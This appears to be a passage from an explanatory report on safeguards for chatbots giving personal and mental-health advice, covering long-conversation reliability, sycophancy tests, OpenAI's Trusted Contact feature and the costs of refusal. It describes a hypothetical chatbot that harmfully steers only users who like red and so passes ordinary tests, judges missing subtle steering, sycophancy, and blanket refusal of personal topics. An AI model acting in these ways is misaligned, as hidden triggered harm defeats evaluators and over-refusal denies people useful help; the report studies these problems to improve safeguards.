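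Long conversations have been a particular weakness. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable as conversations grew longer, and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It later reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

### Testing high-risk conversations separately

Separate tests prevent good results with most users from hiding failures with a few. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

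Such tests work only if they include what triggers the bad behaviour. The chatbot that targeted people who liked red could pass a test written by psychiatrists if none of the invented patients mentioned a favourite colour. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest also inspecting conversations from the model's own training, which outside testers usually can't see. This still depends on the judge detecting the harm, and their judge often missed subtle steering.

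### Referring users to a person

An adviser can also refer a user to someone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died by suicide. Her case shows why a developer might want an adviser to offer referrals, though a referral might not have saved her.

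OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone for the company to alert. If an automatic system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, with a target of one hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message without details of the chat.

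The human review matters because most automatic alerts about rare events are likely to be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

There is little evidence yet on whether the feature helps. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter and several other users had never received a prompt to set up the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, said people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who see themselves as a burden to reach out to others.

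### When caution costs more than it saves

A developer could avoid much of this risk by making the adviser refuse to discuss personal problems, but many people would lose a useful source of advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* notes that many young people find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* cites research in which ChatGPT answered health questions about as accurately as medical experts and seemed more empathetic than professionals.

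Suppose that, in the invented example, a conversation about a personal problem is worth 0.2 units to each user who is not at risk. Refusing everyone would prevent an average harm of 0.1 but lose 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196 in benefits, so it would be worse than validating the at-risk users. If the adviser flagged every at-risk user and 5% of the others, and refused only those it flagged, the lost benefits would fall to about 0.01. Refusing only these users would be worthwhile even though more than two thirds of them were not at risk. Pushing back while continuing the conversation would preserve more of the benefit, and the accurate adviser in Naveed and Fain's study suggests that a model can do this if its developer accepts lower ratings.
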